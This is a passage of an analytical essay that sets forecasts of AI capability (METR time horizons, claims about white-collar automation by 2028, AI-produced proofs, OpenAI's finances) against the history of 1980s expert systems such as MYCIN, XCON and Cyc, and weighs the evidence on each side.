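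People who tried to allow for the faster pace have had trouble too. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. It had not slowed by November, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year. Ajeya Cotra of METR had expected agents to still fail about half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she abandoned that forecast as too low because one new model had already solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, although METR measured it on harder tasks.

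The trend seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, horizons grow by that factor in a little over four months, so the error matters less than it seems to. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

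If the trend continues, the horizon will reach about 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks) in one year and about 2,700 hours (more than a working year) in two. The consequences are much less clear. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that nobody knows what horizon would be enough to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be. They therefore also began to use other measures, including how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

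### Six checks

Each of these checks comes from a mistake that people made about expert systems.

| Check | What went wrong in the 1980s |
|---|---|
| Does the evidence come from a demonstration or from daily use? | R1's prototype configured simple orders with a third of the rules it had five months later |
| Who chose the tasks? | Builders picked narrow, well-documented fields |
| What does it cost to extend the system to one more kind of case? | R1's special situations took more rules than its basic task |
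| How does the system behave outside the range people tested? | MYCIN gave dangerously incomplete advice on cholera |
| Who keeps it up to date, and at what cost? | Half of XCON's rules changed every year |
| Is the claim about a method, a product, an industry or a date? | MYCIN's method passed a blinded test, but doctors never used the product |

This section tests Lifland and colleagues' forecast that AI able to do all white-collar work may well arrive before 2028, and Kapoor and colleagues' view that organisations will set the pace of change.

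The forecast of rapid arrival rests mainly on a METR report about work inside Anthropic, which is better evidence than a demonstration. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed some of the evidence before publication, so outsiders can't check that part.

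Other data from daily use are less favourable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's work. At an 80 percent success rate, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. In another comparison, the projection was 26.7 hours, while the company figures work out at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google.

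Naam's projection is probably too long, since METR later measured a horizon of about 27 hours at only a 50 percent success rate. In METR's early tests, horizons at 80 percent were about a fifth as long as those at 50. By that ratio, the 80 percent horizon would be a little over five hours, still about 27 times OpenAI's. Some of the remaining gap may come from requests that no model could satisfy, such as those where the employee left out something essential. If more than a fifth of requests are like that, no model can reach 80 percent on tasks of any length. But real work does include such requests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

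From the start, the case for slow change has relied on evidence from daily use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, cited unemployment below 5 percent and rising wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. However, Lifland and colleagues would also expect low unemployment in 2026, because they think the decisive systems have yet to arrive. The figures refute predictions of mass unemployment by now, but they are consistent with both of these views.

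Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, and developers can train models most effectively on this kind of task. METR also tried some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

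Companies choose their demonstrations even more freely. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The newsletter pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, that students often write simple operating systems, and that Google had not released the code. It also credited Google for publishing the cost and accepted that agents could now work for very long periods without getting stuck.

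Kapoor and his colleagues choose their examples too. Medicine suits their argument because regulators require slow trials. They also gave agents open-ended research projects, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Software is a much less favourable example, since programmers took up coding agents very quickly in early 2026. AI research may be even less favourable, because the companies that build the models also use them, and can put a better research assistant to work without first persuading a hospital or a regulator.

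For AI to do all white-collar work by 2028, skill at checkable tasks would have to carry over to judgement, or developers would have to teach judgement very quickly, one field at a time. Language models need much less expert work for each new skill than R1 did, so the forecast is more plausible than a similar one about rule-based systems would have been. But METR's results on judgement suggest that skill at checkable tasks still carries over only weakly. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended work.

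Their own claim depends instead on the effort of reorganising each workplace. DEC needed about a year before its staff could maintain XCON without help. Office workers can give a language model instructions in ordinary English, so at least part of the reorganisation now takes less effort. If models also become able to redesign the work around them, the effort could fall much further, and adoption in earlier decades would be a poor guide to future adoption.

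**Behaviour outside the tested range.** Lifland and colleagues checked their forecasting model against METR's report and found that it had failed. They estimated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 percent. They published the failure themselves and brought their dates forward, which is reasonable. But a model that has just missed badly is weak support for a precise new date, and most of their replacement methods extend recent trends.

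Narayanan says his framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research and the better AI that results speeds it up again. MYCIN would have been much safer if its builders had stated its limits this clearly. Lifland and colleagues predict recursive self-improvement, so the framework can't be used as evidence that it won't happen. Narayanan argues separately that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everybody out of work.

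AI models need upkeep. Somebody has to check a model's work again whenever a new version appears, and developers now release versions within weeks of each other. This supports the view that organisations will change slowly. It is a weaker objection to the forecast that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive soon, because such an AI could also do the checking. If companies are still paying large numbers of people to recheck each new model in 2028, that forecast will have failed.

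Lifland and colleagues forecast when a capability will exist, while Kapoor and colleagues describe how fast society will change. Both could be right. A company could have an AI in 2027 that can do any office job, and in 2029 most offices could still work much as they do today. But the two groups disagree about how much a sufficiently capable AI could speed up its own adoption.

Neither claim will be easy to score. A forecaster who gave a 35 percent chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work by 2028 won't have been wrong if that doesn't happen. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is firmer, so it is a better test. Kapoor and colleagues give no date or rate, so their claim could go unrefuted for a long time even if it is wrong, as some sceptical claims from the 1980s did. They could fix this by predicting, for example, how many years it will take half the firms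 that could benefit from a new capability to start using it.

The strongest evidence is for rapid progress inside AI companies, on work that a computer can check. Developers there run the tests, own the workplace and need nobody else's permission. The evidence is much weaker for white-collar work as a whole, and 2028 seems too early to expect rapid progress there.

### Sceptical predictions that have failed

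Some sceptics predicted that language models would only recombine what people already knew. Gebru and Bender (2026) argued in September that AI's recent mathematical results were less novel than they appeared, in *「超知能」近づく？* ("Is superintelligence approaching?"). Later results make that view very hard to hold about AI in general.

Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that in September about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours. They proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about which quantities a computer can calculate efficiently that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, described the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

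Another November result is especially hard to explain as repetition because it contradicted the prevailing opinion. OpenAI's system proved that multiplying two very large tables of numbers, each with n rows and n columns, takes about n to the power of 2.25 steps and no fewer. Andreas Maier explained in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that many researchers had expected the power to be 2.

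The sceptics are still right to question who deserves the credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up his method for the fluid problem after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this. Even if he is right, OpenAI's agents turned the method into a proof.

Mathematics is also the field where computers can check answers most thoroughly, so these proofs are weaker evidence about work that needs judgement. They also don't show that a model will succeed at any particular problem. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, about 9 percent of the roughly 4,000 it had given its model, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. That success rate is extraordinary for open problems in mathematics, especially with mostly a single prompt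 each, but it is too low for a hospital or a bank to rely on.

Marcus's 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* was wrong as a prediction that progress was about to stall. He can fairly reply that today's systems use programs and proof checkers, the kind of symbolic tools he recommended. But the language model finds the proof and the checker only confirms it, so he was too pessimistic about how much neural networks could do. His concern about reliability has held up better, given how often some leading models still guess.

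Part of Haigh's column is also out of date. In February 2025 he could say that language models helped productivity mostly by predicting text for programmers. By November 2026 the best agent was completing about two in five freelance projects at a professional standard. His warning about investors doesn't depend on the earlier claim, because he expected them to lose money even if the technology succeeded.

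### Revenue and losses

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). So it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it received. Adjusted for inflation, about three days of OpenAI's revenue equals Harmon's estimate of what all American suppliers of expert system tools earned in 1989. OpenAI's sales are far beyond the experimental purchases that inflated the earlier market.

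*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, a Fortune article from December 2026, puts annualised revenue at about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier. Two months is too short to show that demand has peaked.

We can't judge whether a method works by how much its investors lose. Haigh points out that railways transformed the United States even though European investors overbuilt them, and that Cisco, briefly the world's most valuable company in 2000, later fell out of the top 50 despite higher sales and profits. Cheap downloadable models could undercut today's leading AI developers, as ordinary workstations undercut Symbolics. The developers' investors would lose money, while companies that use AI would pay less for it.

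A financial collapse could still slow the research. Training the largest models costs billions of dollars, so universities could not take over that work the way they kept neural network research going in the 1990s. In this respect, neural networks now depend more on industry than expert systems did.

### How far the comparison holds

The history of expert systems shows that a method can match specialists, save a large company millions of dollars and attract government money in several countries, and still not lead to general intelligence. We can't estimate from one case how often this happens, and people tend to choose cases that fit what they already expect, such as expert systems if they expect a collapse or the internet if they are enthusiasts. A better estimate would need a fair sample of technologies that had reached a similar stage, including those that fulfilled much of their promise,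 such as relational databases and the internet.

The AI industry is also much larger now. Senator reports that typical estimates put investment in expert systems at about $1 billion a year in 1985, compared with more than $252 billion of corporate investment in AI in 2024. After inflation, the 2024 figure is more than 80 times as large, although the two may not cover the same things. Specialised hardware, which once came from small firms such as Symbolics, now comes from some of the richest companies in the world. This much money gives developers more chances to overcome an obstacle, but it also means that moderate success could disappoint investors.

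Many more organisations use AI now than used expert systems in the 1980s. Senator cites a figure of 78 percent using AI for at least one function, while in 1987 only 13 percent of the large companies in Butler Cox's survey had an expert system in operation. But an organisation that uses AI for one function may use it very little, and Senator also cites a finding that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Counting trials as future successes would be a serious mistake now, as it was in 1987. Ordinary people have also adopted AI without waiting for their employers. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a meeting of historians that people were adopting it in "the most normal way imaginable".

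The most important difference is that the same language model can draft a contract, repair a program and prove a theorem, while each expert system was limited to one field. That narrowness did the most to hold expert systems back, so the comparison is weakest there. It is stronger on how people misjudge evidence, because a forecaster can wrongly assume that a system that works in a demonstration will work in daily use, whatever method the system uses.

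Comparing today's AI with expert systems would become seriously misleading if AI began to speed up its own development. R1 never wrote its own rules, and the nearest precedent is Lenat's plan for Cyc to learn by reading. The faster progress that METR estimates at Anthropic may be the first sign of a feedback loop that Cyc never achieved. That loop could also level off, for example if models learn to run experiments but not to choose worthwhile ones. Cyc's might have levelled off too, even if it had started to read.

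The amount of knowledge added to Cyc per person never rose sharply, and a similar measurement would help test today's forecasts. If AI is driving its own progress, laboratories should get steadily more improvement from the same number of researchers and the same computing power. Anthropic and its competitors have the records to show whether this is happening, and outsiders will have trouble judging any forecast for 2027 until the companies publish those records.
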